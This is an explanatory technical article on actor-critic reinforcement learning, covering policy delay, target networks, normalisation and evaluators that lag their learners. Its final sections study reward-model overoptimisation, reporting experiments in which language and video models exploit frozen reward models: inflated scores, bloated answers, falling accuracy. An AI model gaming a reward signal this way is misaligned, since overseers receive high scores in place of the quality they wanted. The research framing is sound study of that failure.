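TD3 and the retuned DDPG use a learning rate of 0.001 for both the actor and the critics. The OpenAI baseline version of DDPG, which Fujimoto and colleagues also compare with TD3, uses 0.001 for the critic and 0.0001 for the actor. The sum of step sizes is twice as large for TD3's critics as for its actor, and ten times as large for the baseline's critic as for its actor. TD3 therefore has less timescale separation than an algorithm it beat on most tasks, just as TTUR had less than the WGAN-GP baseline it beat. Many other settings differ between TD3 and the OpenAI baseline, so this does not show that a low ratio is better, but separation alone cannot explain TD3's success.

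A delay and a lower learning rate also have different effects at the same average speed. Suppose that every actor step of length 0.1 adds 0.32 of overrating, as in the example, that a shorter step adds proportionally less, and that each critic update removes a tenth of whatever overrating is left. Once the cycle has settled:

| Actor's schedule | Overrating when the actor takes its next step | Distance the actor moves in 1,000 critic updates |
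|---|---|---|
| Step of 0.1 after every critic update | 2.88 | 100 |
| Step of 0.1 after every 2nd update | 1.36 | 50 |
| Step of 0.1 after every 10th update | 0.17 | 10 |
| Step of 0.01 after every update | 0.29 | 10 |
| Step of 0.1 after every 20th update | 0.04 | 5 |

The third and fourth rows have the same ratio of ten and the same average overrating over the whole cycle. But with the delay, the actor moves only after the critic has had ten updates to correct itself, so the actor's gradient comes from a better critic. The low learning rate averages out more of the noise in the actor's gradient but requires ten actor updates instead of one.

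Fujimoto and colleagues recommend delaying the actor's update until the critic's error is as small as possible. Two critic updates per actor update fall well short of that. In the example, they remove 19% of the overrating, and a real critic is probably slower, because its targets contain its own predictions and come from copies that need hundreds of steps to catch up. Fujimoto and colleagues also say that the delay creates a two-timescale algorithm of the kind that convergence proofs often require, but a constant ratio of two is closer to Di Castro and Meir's single-timescale setting. Setting d = 2 is better understood as halving the actor's interference with the critic, with little downside, than as letting the critic finish learning.

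### Many critic updates per environment step

The last column of the table shows why a long delay is unattractive when the number of critic updates is fixed. The alternative is to update the actor at the same rate and the critic more often. *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang et al., 2021) does this with REDQ, which updates the critic 20 times and the actor once per environment step. That ratio is ten times TD3's.

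REDQ builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm similar to TD3 whose actor chooses actions at random from a distribution and earns a bonus for staying unpredictable. Raising the number of critic updates in SAC without other changes made its performance worse. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overestimation that builds up over the repeated updates. According to *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a high ratio of critic updates to interactions trains the critic sufficiently on few interactions but increases the bias.

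More critic updates reduce the tracking error only if the critic's targets are sound. A critic that takes 20 steps on the same stored experience gets closer to its targets, and when those targets contain its own overestimates, it learns them more thoroughly. Extra discriminator steps in a GAN don't have this side effect, because the discriminator trains on correct labels.

REDQ trains ten critics and uses the lower estimate from a random pair of them, which makes the targets more conservative. It was stable at an update-to-data ratio of 20 and matched or exceeded a leading algorithm that learns a model of its environment. DroQ, introduced in *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, keeps this ratio but replaces the ten critics with a few that randomly switch off some of their units during training.

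*Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) also found that extra critic updates needed a second change to be useful. CrossQ, a later relative of SAC, did not converge reliably with five critic updates per environment step. When training also controlled the size of the network's weights, five updates were stable, and the algorithm was competitive with BRO, which uses twice as many.

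### Separate phases for the actor and the critic

In PPO, the actor and the critic usually train together on the same fresh batch of experience, for the same number of passes. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020) introduces a method of the same name that separates their training. According to the paper, a value function can often be trained with much more reuse of old experience than a policy can, so there is no reason to train both the same amount.

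The method alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, which repeats several times, both networks train on new experience as in PPO, and the algorithm saves the states and the critic's targets. The auxiliary phase then trains the critic again on all the saved data and transfers features the critic has learned into the actor's network, with a penalty that keeps the actor's behaviour nearly the same. The critic gets its extra training only in this phase. In the policy phase, the two networks train at about the same speed, since the default is one pass for each.

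That default may sometimes leave the critic undertrained. *Syllabus* (2024), a paper on choosing training tasks, combined the method with a scheme that selects game levels using the critic's predictions. With one critic pass, this combination did worse than choosing levels at random, but with three it matched random selection. The proposed explanation is that inaccurate predictions led to a poor choice of levels. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment did not measure the critic's error.

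A critic can also get too much training. *DNA* (2022) separates PPO into three phases, for the policy, the critic and the transfer between them, each with its own optimiser and number of passes. It uses only the current batch, and argues that the better solution for a critic that overfits recent data is "simply to train less". The best number of critic passes thus depends on how much fresh data each pass has, and the ratio of critic to actor updates does not capture this.

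### The delay since 2023

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the standard explanation, that the delay lets the critic get closer to a useful estimate before the actor follows the critic's gradient. Recent experimental results are more mixed.

*CrossQ* (Bhatt, Palenicek et al., 2024) removes the target networks from SAC and adds batch normalisation, which rescales the critic's activations using the statistics of each batch. It also raises the policy delay from 1 to 3. Resetting the delay to 1 had a very small effect on five of six tasks and mattered only on Ant, which suggests that the actor's speed matters little on most of these tasks. This is a cleaner test of the actor's speed than the TD3 ablation because CrossQ has no target networks for the delay to slow down. The SB3-Contrib library still uses a default delay of 3 in its version of CrossQ.

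CrossQ's results are also evidence against a close link between overestimation and poor performance. With one critic update per environment step, CrossQ matched or beat REDQ and DroQ on most tasks in about a quarter of the time, even though REDQ generally had the smallest error in its value estimates. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the relationship between this error and the return is complex. An actor can do well with a critic that overrates all actions by a similar amount, because a constant error doesn't change the slope, and the slope was the source of the harm in the two-component example.

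Algorithms that simulate thousands of robots in parallel make the ratio of actor to critic updates easier to study because they can run the actor and the critic as separate processes. In *Parallel Q-Learning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) do this with an algorithm based on DDPG. The process that trains the actor uses its own copy of the critic and refreshes it only periodically, so the actor can train against an outdated critic, a lag that TD3 lacks. They warn that updating the actor too often may make it overfit to a stale critic and explore badly, while updating it too rarely slows learning.

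In their measurements, performance after a fixed training time changed little over a wide range of actor-to-critic update ratios between these extremes, and one actor update per two critic updates generally worked well. The amount of critic training relative to new data had a larger effect. On a simulated hand, four critic updates per round of data were best with 2,048 or 4,096 environments, and twelve were best with 8,192 or more.

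*FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) adapted TD3 to humanoid robots and solved a range of benchmark tasks in under three hours on one GPU. It performs only 2 to 8 updates for every 128 to 4,096 parallel environment steps, but each update uses a batch of 32,768 transitions instead of TD3's 100. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues tested eight design choices, including the batch size, the lower-of-two-critics rule and the number of updates per step, but not the policy delay. Very large batches make each critic update less noisy, so they may partly substitute for the delay, though nobody has shown this for FastTD3.

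Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present the clearest challenge to d = 2 in *Improving Policy Exploitation in Online Reinforcement Learning with Instant Retrospect Action*. They argue that the delay stops the actor from promptly using what the critic has learned. Their algorithm, IRA, extends TD3 by pulling the actor towards the best-rated of ten similar actions it has already tried, and by training the critic to distinguish between neighbouring actions. With these additions, d = 1 beat d = 2 on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, but d = 2 was significantly better on HalfCheetah.

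This nearly reverses the 2018 result, in which the delay helped on Hopper and Ant and did nothing for HalfCheetah. The best d depends on the rest of the algorithm as well as on the task. One likely reason is that IRA's pull towards known actions already limits how far the actor can drift into regions where the critic is wrong, so the delay has less drift to prevent. Gao and colleagues also found that value error grows in plain TD3 with d = 1 but not in IRA with d = 1. They show no matching curve for TD3 with d = 2, so the experiment does not show how much of that error the delay would have removed.

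| Algorithm | Critic updates per environment step | Critic updates per actor update |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 1 | 2 |
| REDQ and DroQ | 20 | 20 |
| CrossQ | 1 | 3 |
| Parallel Q-Learning | 8 per step of all environments together | 2 |
| IRA | 1 | 1 |

The largest effect of a delay comes from a setting in which the actor cannot test its own actions. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) trains an actor and a critic to schedule jobs on machines, using only a fixed set of randomly generated schedules. The delay mattered more than any other component of the algorithm. Removing it widened the gap in schedule quality by 11.7% on the smallest training problems (10 × 5), 38.5% on medium ones (15 × 10) and 112.8% on the largest (20 × 10).

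A possible explanation is the overestimation loop. An actor that learns online eventually tries the actions its critic overrates, and the worse-than-predicted results enter the critic's training data. With a fixed dataset, the critic never gets this correction, and larger problems have more untried actions for it to misjudge. Updating the actor less often gives the critic more updates on the data it has before the actor changes again, though it does not supply the missing data.

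## Target networks and Polyak averaging

Policy delay slows the actor, whereas a target network delays the critic's training targets by computing them with an older copy of the critic. This lag affects the critic's evaluations of the actor only indirectly.

### Hard and soft updates

Target networks became standard with DQN (deep Q-network), a 2015 system that learned to play Atari games. DQN has no actor. Its network estimates the value of every available action, and the program usually takes the action with the highest estimate. If the same network also supplied the training targets, every update would change both the prediction and the target, and errors could compound. DQN therefore computes its targets from a frozen copy of the network, which it overwrites with the current weights every K updates. Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, call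 this a hard update.

DDPG uses a soft update, also known as Polyak averaging. After every critic update, the copy's weights w̄ move a small way towards the current weights w:

w̄ ← τw + (1 − τ)w̄

The Polyak rate τ determines how old the copy is. After repeated updates, the weights from j updates ago make up a share τ(1 − τ)^j of the copy, so its mean age is Σ_{j≥0} j τ(1 − τ)^j = (1 − τ)/τ updates. TD3 uses τ = 0.005, so its copies are 199 updates old on average. This is about 398 critic steps, because TD3 updates its copies only at every second critic step.

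The age of a hard copy runs from 0 to K − 1 updates, with a mean of (K − 1)/2, so K = 399 gives the same mean age, 199 updates, as a soft copy with τ = 0.005. But the hard copy is never more than 398 updates old, while the soft copy puts 37% of its averaging weight on versions more than 199 updates old and 5% on versions at least 600 updates old.

### A critic that runs away from its target

Suppose a critic has a single weight w and values state A at w and state B at 2w. A leads to B, B ends the episode, and every reward is zero, so the correct weight is 0. The training data contain only the step from A to B. The target for A is then 2γw, and with a critic learning rate of b the update is

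w ← w + b(2γw − w) = w[1 + b(2γ − 1)]

For any discount γ above 1/2, w grows without limit. With γ = 0.99 and b = 0.1, w grows by 9.8% per update, so a weight of 1 reaches about 11,500 after 100 updates. Each update raises A's value towards the target, but it also raises B's value, and therefore the target, by about twice as much.

Sutton and Barto, the authors of a standard textbook, named the combination behind this failure the deadly triad. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, lists its parts as function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which means training on data from a different policy than the one being evaluated. The example needs all three:

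- With a separate weight for each state, raising A would leave B alone.
- With observed returns as targets, A's target would be 0.
- With on-policy data, every visit to A would bring a visit to B, whose target is 0. Together the two updates would change w by about −3bw.

Training against a frozen copy with weight w̄ greatly slows the growth of w but does not stop it. The target for A stays at 2γw̄, so training to convergence brings w to exactly 2γw̄. The next copy starts from that value, so each refresh multiplies w by 2γ, or 1.98 at γ = 0.99. If the copy is refreshed every 100 updates, a weight of 1 grows to about 930 after 1,000 updates, compared with about 10⁴⁰ under plain bootstrapping.

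A softly updated target network fails in the same way. At τ = 0.005, w doubles roughly every 150 updates, and a smaller τ slows this growth without stopping it.

### When a frozen copy restores stability

A copy can cure divergence that arises because some weights learn too slowly to correct others. Take two states with their own weights, u and v, and zero rewards. The discounted value of the state that follows the first is 1.5u − 2v, and that of the state that follows the second is u − v. The data contain the second state a tenth as often as the first. The average updates are then

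u ← u + b(0.5u − 2v)

v ← v + 0.1b(u − 2v)

Without v, u would grow. Increasing u raises v, which pushes u back down, but v updates too slowly to stabilize u, so u and v spiral outwards.

Training fully against a frozen copy replaces u by 1.5u − 2v and v by u − v. Starting from u = v = 1, u and v are 0.31 and 0.13 after four refreshes of the copy, and −0.04 and −0.05 after eight. Freezing the copy lets v catch up before u's target moves again. At b = 0.1, the pair diverges unless the copy is kept for at least 69 updates.

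*Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) reports this pattern on Baird's counterexample, a small test problem on which plain bootstrapping diverges. With γ = 0.99 and a constant learning rate of 0.01, the critic diverged when the target network stayed fixed for 1, 5 or 10 updates, and converged when it stayed fixed for 500 or more.

The analysis also shows that target networks lose this benefit if the learning rate shrinks to zero. In the example with u and v, cutting b from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the necessary interval from 69 updates to about 690. If the rate keeps falling, any fixed interval eventually becomes too short, and K small steps against a frozen copy become equivalent to K plain steps.

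### What the proofs add to the copy

Fellows and colleagues proved that, if the learning rate is constant and not too large, training converges to a neighbourhood of the solution when the interval between target network updates is long enough. The neighbourhood shrinks as the learning rate decreases. They suggest keeping the rate fixed until progress stops and then lowering it, while using the shortest interval that keeps training stable.

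The theorem has two main conditions. The loss for fitting a frozen target must have curvature between two fixed positive bounds, as in ordinary regression. Fitting each target fully must bring the weights closer to the solution at every refresh. The example with u and v satisfies a version of the second condition, because its weights shrink over several refreshes. The example with w and 2w fails the second condition, which requires 2γ < 1 in that case.

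Fellows and colleagues also claim that adding a penalty on the gap between the current weights and the copy can always satisfy the second condition without moving the solution. However, the penalty does not make the critic with a single weight converge. Let h be the strength of the pull towards the fitted value, and j be how strongly the target depends on the copy. Without the penalty, h is 1 and j is 2γ, and each refresh multiplies w by j/h. The penalty changes h and j but leaves h − j at 1 − 2γ, which is negative. The theorem requires h to be positive, and j/h is above 1 for every positive h.

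Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, proved convergence for soft updates by changing the problem more. They use Borkar's scheme with the critic as the fast network and its copy as the slow one, and the same step-size condition that Konda and Tsitsiklis placed on the actor and critic. Their theorem for evaluating a fixed policy also requires:

- a linear critic with independent features that are not too large
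- data that eventually cover every state and action
- a ridge penalty, (η/2)‖w‖², on the critic's weights
- two projections, which pull the weights back whenever they leave a large ball

The ridge penalty is the main reason the weight converges in the example. With it, full fitting takes w to 2γw̄/(1 + η), so the weight shrinks if η is larger than 2γ − 1, which is 0.98 at γ = 0.99.

The penalty also pulls every solution towards zero, which is harmless here only because the correct w is zero. Suppose instead that the step from A gives a reward of −0.98 and the step from B, which ends the episode, gives a reward of 2. The true values of A and B are then 1 and 2, which w = 1 reproduces exactly. With η = 1.5, training converges to w = −1.88, so the critic's estimate for B is −3.8 instead of 2. Every penalty large enough to make training converge gives w the wrong sign.

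Zhang and colleagues bound the error and point out that it can be arbitrarily large without the penalty. Their bound is loose when the data rarely include some state-action pair, and it is infinite in this example because the data never include B. A target network with a penalty can therefore make training stable without making the values usable.

*Regularized Q-learning* (2022) criticises the projection as hard to implement and proposes a regularised single-timescale method. Zhang and colleagues expected the projections to matter little because the balls are usually so large that the weights rarely leave them. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) analysed convergence with a target variable and no actor. According to Fellows and colleagues, its finite-time bounds cover linear critics trained on-policy with nearly perfect fitting between updates. Linear critics also converge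 on-policy without a target network, so this result does not explain why deep learning needs one.

The triad can cause divergence but does not always do so. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) points out that DQN combines all three parts and still learned to play many Atari games.

### The Hopper experiment

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether the actor contributes to the divergence. They trained critics on the simulated Hopper robot with τ = 1 (equivalent to no target network), 0.1 and 0.01, and tracked the estimated value of a randomly chosen state.

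When the policy stayed fixed, the estimates converged similarly at all three rates, though they fluctuated more at τ = 1. When the policy kept learning from the current critic, the estimates diverged wildly if the targets updated quickly. In this experiment, then, a neural network critic that bootstrapped without a target network diverged only when the actor was also learning from it. This suggests that on Hopper the target network mainly guards against the overestimation loop described in the previous section.

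A slow copy can weaken the loop by filtering out brief errors. Suppose an actor update makes the critic overrate an action by 0.32, and the error disappears after ten critic updates. At τ = 1, the full 0.32 enters the training targets for those ten updates. At τ = 0.005, the copy absorbs only 4.9% of the error, or about 0.016. The copy takes in the correction just as slowly, but it has only that small error to correct. An error that lasts for thousands of updates enters the copy almost in full.

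The experiment covers one robot and plots value estimates, not returns. Still, it shows why a result about fixed policies may have little relevance to actor-critic training.

### A lagged copy as a second opinion

An older copy of the critic might help correct the current one, since the two could make different mistakes. Double DQN relies on this idea. Ordinary DQN uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high. In Double DQN, the current network chooses the next action and the target network evaluates it, so an action that the current network overrates by chance gets a less inflated estimate.

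Fujimoto and colleagues built an actor-critic version of Double DQN, called DDQN-AC, in which the current actor proposes the next action and the target critic rates it. It overestimated values about as much as DDPG. They explain that the policy changes slowly in actor-critic training, so the current and target networks stay too similar to give independent estimates. They also tried DQ-AC, which trains two actors and two critics and uses each critic's target network to rate the other actor's actions.

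The table shows the average return over ten trials. Every variant includes the policy delay and TD3's noise on target actions.

| Variant | Source of the rating in the training target | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN-AC | Copy of the same critic | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
| DQ-AC | Copy of the other critic | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| TD3 | Lower rating from two critics' copies | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |

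On Ant, DDQN-AC's return was about a quarter of TD3's, and little more than the 850 that TD3 reached without its rule of taking the lower value estimate. A separately trained critic helped more than a lagged copy, and taking the lower estimate helped most. On HalfCheetah, DDQN-AC had the highest return of the three, so overestimation does not hurt every task equally.

A much older copy's estimates would differ more from the current critic's, but partly because they would evaluate an earlier actor. Lag alone therefore can't provide an independent check, because a copy recent enough to evaluate the current actor also shares most of the current critic's errors.

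### The cost of slow targets

Bootstrapping passes information about rewards back one state at a time, and a target network adds a delay at every state. If a critic discovers a reward 20 steps ahead and the target network is a hard copy refreshed every 500 updates, the information takes about 20 refreshes, or 10,000 updates, to reach the starting state. With soft updates at τ = 0.005, each state adds a delay of about 200 updates, or 4,000 in total. Methods that use several observed rewards in each target need fewer bootstrapping steps, which reduces the delay.

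Pleiss and colleagues describe the choice of τ or K as a trade-off between stability and recency. Their method, TARL, keeps the target network but trains only on the transitions where its targets agree best with the current network's. To find them, it draws more stored transitions than it needs and computes each one's target with both networks. The agreement score is highest when the update toward the target network's target is in the same direction as the update toward the current network's, and no larger.

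TARL raised the median peak score by 38% on Atari-10, a set of ten games whose results approximate those on the full suite of 57. Running time rose by less than 4%. The higher score supports the idea that some stale targets do harm, but the gain comes from choosing which data to train on and does not measure all the harm the lag causes.

The motivating experiment is weaker evidence. In DQN runs on four small games, the current network's weights were closer to the next copy's weights than the existing copy's were in 97.8% of snapshots, and the distance was 32.4% smaller on average. But the next copy is the current network at the next refresh, so the current network always ends up there. Weights that took purely random steps would give nearly the same numbers, because with many weights the remaining distance would fall like the square root of the remaining updates and be a third smaller on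 average. The result therefore does not show that the current network's values are more accurate.

### Training without a target network

Methods that drop the target network need another way to stop the target from running away. Normalisation is the main candidate.

*CrossNorm* (Bhatt, Argus and colleagues, 2019) uses a form of batch normalisation, which first subtracts each feature's average over the batch. During training, the critic receives stored actions in the current state and the present actor's actions in the next state. Normalising these two batches separately subtracts a different average from each, which distorts the comparison between prediction and target, so CrossNorm normalises them together.

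The example with w and 2w shows why this can help. The features of A and B are 1 and 2, and their joint average is 1.5. After subtraction they become −0.5 and 0.5, so the critic values A at −0.5w and B at 0.5w. Training on A alone now gives

w ← w[1 − 0.25b(1 + γ)]

The weight shrinks for any discount, even without a copy or a penalty. Raising A's value now lowers B's, so the target moves towards the prediction.

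Bhatt, Argus and colleagues tested DDPG on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant. Without a target network or normalisation, it learned none of the four tasks. With CrossNorm and no target network, it trained stably and beat the baseline with a target network on all four. Layer normalisation, which normalises the features of each input separately, also made training stable without a target network, but average performance was worse than with one. On a fixed set of a million Walker transitions, subtracting the joint average alone prevented divergence.

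TD3 was harder to stabilise. CrossNorm did not help consistently until it used running averages over many batches, with 99% of the weight on the stored actions.

CrossQ applies the joint normalisation to SAC, where τ = 1 can otherwise make the weights and value estimates explode. Bhatt and colleagues found that bounded activation functions also prevented this, while training with ReLU units and no normalisation diverged. On the Humanoid task, CrossQ took 35 minutes to train, compared with 27 for SAC. A version with smaller critics took 26 minutes, so the extra time came mainly from CrossQ's wider critics.

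These results come from changing several things at once, and batch normalisation works poorly with target networks because the target network's running averages do not match the actions it has to evaluate. So CrossQ shows that actor-critic training can work without a target network, but not how much the target network was hurting SAC's performance. CrossQ can also be brittle to tune on the DeepMind Control tasks unless training controls the size of the weights, according to *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (2025).

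In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) provide a theoretical case for layer normalisation, which limits the length of the final layer's feature vector to 1 in every state. In the one-weight critic, if B has the maximum feature of 1 and A has a feature a between 0 and 1, training on A changes w by b·a(γ − a)w. This is largest when a = γ/2, where the growth rate is bγ²/4. At γ = 0.99 that is about 0.245b, compared with 0.98b in the original example.

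Gallici and colleagues derive the same γ²/4 limit for general critics whose final activation has a slope of at most 1. The limit does not depend on how far the data are from the current policy, and a weight penalty slightly stronger than γ²/4 removes the remaining growth.

They prove that a wide enough critic with layer normalisation and this penalty converges without a target network, even with off-policy data. The proof assumes bounded weights, smooth activations and a learning rate that shrinks to zero. Convergence also does not guarantee correct values, as the ridge example showed. In their experiments, Baird's counterexample needed a small penalty, while layer normalisation alone was enough everywhere else.

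PQN is a version of DQN without a target network or a large store of past experience. It runs many copies of the environment in parallel and trains on the fresh data. On Atari-10, it outscored PPO and trained in 1 hour, compared with 2.5 hours for PPO. On the full Atari suite, it matched the median score of Rainbow, a much more complex relative of DQN, and trained about 50 times faster, though it needed somewhat more experience to reach that score. In Craftax, an open-ended survival game, PQN scored 16% of the maximum, compared with 15.3% for PPO.

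PQN relies on more than normalisation to train without a target network. Its targets mix observed rewards with predictions from later states, and λ = 0.65 did much better than λ = 0, which bootstraps from the very next state. Training on fresh data also keeps the critic closer to on-policy learning. PQN thus weakens two parts of the triad, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, in addition to bounding the features. Batch normalisation throughout the network could lower PQN's Atari scores, and adding CrossQ's other changes lowered them further.

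Despite these results, Pleiss and colleagues describe target networks as the de facto standard in value-based reinforcement learning. The evidence supports treating them as one optional way to stabilise a critic's bootstrapping, with the drawback of slower learning.

### Averaging a GAN's generator

GAN training uses the same averaging formula for a different purpose. Practitioners keep a running average of the generator's weights and use it to produce the final images. The averaged copy usually has no effect on training, because the discriminator trains on images from the current generator, and the current generator trains on the discriminator's scores.

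Fiez and Ratliff found a factor of 0.9999 most useful for averaging the generator's weights, which corresponds to τ = 0.0001 and a mean age of 9,999 updates. If the weights circle the solution once every 1,000 updates, as they can in a GAN without enough damping, the averaged weights trace a circle about 1.6% as large. With a factor of 0.99, the circle is about 85% as large. The unaveraged weights keep circling in both cases.

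A generator average that old can perform poorly early in training, when the weights are still improving quickly, but practitioners can wait until later to use it or keep several averages and compare them. A critic, however, has to learn from its target network throughout training, and at τ = 0.0001 the target network's predictions would be about 10,000 updates old.

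## Exploitation when the evaluator falls behind

Target networks cause grading lag only indirectly. The lag is direct when the evaluator itself falls behind, and in the extreme case the evaluator stops training while the learner continues. For a GAN, the result of this extreme case follows from simple arithmetic.

### The best reply to a frozen discriminator

A frozen discriminator gives every image a fixed score. The generator's average score weights each image's score by how often the generator produces that image. This average is highest when all the weight is on the highest-scoring image, so the generator does best by mapping every noise vector to that image. Both generator losses favour the same image because both improve as D(x) rises, and neither rewards variety.

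Suppose a dataset contains three kinds of picture in equal numbers, and the generator produces them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The best-response discriminator outputs 0.40, 0.53 and 0.63 for the three kinds, and V, which the generator tries to lower, is −1.35. Against a best-response discriminator, no generator can bring V below −log 4, about −1.39, and only a generator that matches the data exactly reaches that value.

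If the discriminator is frozen and the generator produces only the third kind, V drops to −1.66, lower than a perfect generator could reach against an up-to-date discriminator. When the discriminator trains again, its output for the third kind falls to 0.25 and V jumps to −0.75, far worse for the generator than at the start. The generator's gain existed only because the discriminator was frozen, like the learner's gain against a frozen evaluator in the minmax game.

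Training the generator to completion against a fixed discriminator is one way to cause mode collapse, as Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014. Retraining the discriminator afterwards does not restore variety by itself. If the data has three kinds of sample and the generator produces only one, the retrained discriminator outputs 1 for the two missing kinds. A generator that again trains to completion then switches to one of those, and the pair can cycle through the three kinds indefinitely. Real generators change in small steps, which gives the discriminator time to respond if the schedule updates it often enough.

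### Anticipating the discriminator's response

*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) addresses the problem by changing the generator's loss rather than the update schedule. Before each generator update, the algorithm simulates K discriminator updates and computes V with the simulated discriminator. The generator's gradient passes back through those K updates, so it accounts for how the discriminator would change in response to the generator. K = 0 is ordinary GAN training, and as K grows, the simulated discriminator approaches the best response.

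In the three-picture example, suppose the discriminator has a separate output for each kind of picture and a learning rate of 1. The table compares V if the generator keeps its current mix with V if it collapses onto the third kind.

| Simulated discriminator updates | V for the current mix | V after collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.35 | −1.66 |
| 1 | −1.35 | −1.38 |
| 2 | −1.35 | −1.24 |
| Trained to completion | −1.35 | −0.75 |

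With one simulated update, collapse still looks slightly better than the current mix, and with two it looks worse. The number needed depends on the discriminator's learning rate, and at a rate of 0.1 it is more than ten. According to the 2019 survey *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision*, unrolling can prevent mode collapse. The example suggests that it works only when K is large enough for the simulated discriminator to react, and every extra step adds computation to the generator's update.

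### Reward models that train only once

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning with a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. Its score replaces the environment's reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used human comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari agents, with feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. For language models, researchers usually fit the reward model once to a fixed set of comparisons and then freeze it.

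Most such procedures also penalise the language model for moving away from its starting probabilities, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. With a penalty of weight κ, the best reply is to multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(score/κ) and rescale the results to add up to 1, so the model no longer puts all its probability on one answer.

The protection depends on κ. Suppose the starting model gives a bad answer one time in a million, and the reward model scores it 3 points above all the others. With κ = 1, the odds of the bad answer rise by a factor of 20 and are still negligible. With κ = 0.2, the factor is about 3.3 million, and the bad answer makes up 77% of the output.

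*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard reference on this kind of exploitation. Human raters were too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold-standard" reward model to supply the labels. They trained other reward models on those labels, optimised language models against them, and measured the results with the gold-standard model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the finding: the gold score rises like the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and then declines. The trained reward models stayed fixed, so these laws describe how far a learner can safely move from its starting model while the evaluator is frozen. They do not cover an evaluator that is updated from time to time.

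*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains part of the decline. A reward model too simple to represent people's preferences exactly can fit the starting model's answers as well as possible, but different weights would fit better once the answers change. Even unlimited training data from the starting model would not solve this.

### How long an evaluator can stay frozen

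A small example shows how refitting the reward model helps and how often it is needed. Let x be how much longer a language model's answers are than at the start of training, in hundreds of words, and let their true quality be 2x − x², which peaks at x = 1. The reward model can only represent a straight line. If the answers are spread evenly around an average of x, the best-fitting line has slope 2 − 2x. Each update increases x by 0.01 times the slope of the reward model's line.

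A reward model fitted at the start has slope 2, so the answers grow by two words per update. After 50 updates they reach the ideal length. After 100 updates they are 200 words longer than at the start and no better, but the reward model scores them 4 points higher.

Now refit the reward model every N updates. Each interval multiplies the gap to the ideal length by 1 − 0.02N.

| Updates between refits | x after one, two and three intervals | What happens |
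|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2, 0.36, 0.49 | Length approaches the ideal smoothly |
| 50 | 1, 1, 1 | Length reaches the ideal at once |
| 90 | 1.8, 0.36, 1.51 | Length overshoots but settles |
| 110 | 2.2, −0.44, 2.73 | Each swing is larger than the last |

Training is stable here as long as N is below 100. Halving the learner's learning rate doubles that limit, because stability depends on how far the answers move between refits. A safe interval measured in updates is therefore a poor guide to the safe interval for another model or learning rate. A reward model that could represent the curve would help, but only if its training data included answers long enough to show where the curve turns down.

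### Frozen and updated evaluators compared

Four experiments from 2025 and 2026, three with language models and one with video, compare training a learner against a frozen evaluator with training it against an updated one.

The first is the comparison by Chi and colleagues from the opening section. In the updated run, the student and the discriminator train together for one warm-up epoch on the teacher's answers, then for two more epochs in which each batch updates both once. In the other run, the discriminator trains for two epochs before it is frozen.

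In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained two language models, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion weights, on mathematics problems. The reward model sees the question, the language model's solution and the correct answer, and estimates whether the solution is right. In the run that updates the reward model, it takes one step for each step of the language model. Each of its training pairs contains a solution that a rule-based checker accepted and a copy that another language model altered to end in a wrong answer. On a test set, the checker accepted only 63% of the correct solutions, but 96% of those it accepted were correct.

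*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) studies language models whose output is continuous during generation, so the gradient can pass from the critic into the model, as in DDPG. One task is Game24, where the model must combine given numbers to make 24. The updated run refits the critic after every actor step.

*CoRe* (Su, Han et al., 2026) optimised a 1.3-billion-weight video generator against a reward model that scores the generator's internal representation of a video. The updated version takes ten reward-model steps per generator step and trains the reward model to prefer good real videos to both bad real videos and the generator's current ones.

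| Frozen evaluator in | Score | Quality | When they separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | Discriminator's score, which the student is trained to raise | Answers grow to as many as 1,300 tokens, against a teacher average of 329 on the main test | After about 300 steps |
| Hong and colleagues | Jumps to nearly 1.0 | Accuracy on the MATH500 test falls from 58% to below 52% | Around step 120 |
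| *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards* | Rises from about 3 to over 80 logits | Success on the training batch falls from 78% to 0% | Between iterations 250 and 1,500 |
| Su, Han and colleagues | Levels off near 0.95 within about 20 updates | Videos blur by step 15 and collapse by step 100 | Within the first 15 updates |

A logit is a score before it is converted to a probability, and a logit of 3 corresponds to a 95% chance of success. The Game24 critic at first assigned fairly high probabilities of success to solutions that were mostly right, but later assigned probabilities close to 1 to solutions that were all wrong. Pretraining it on more examples did not prevent this.

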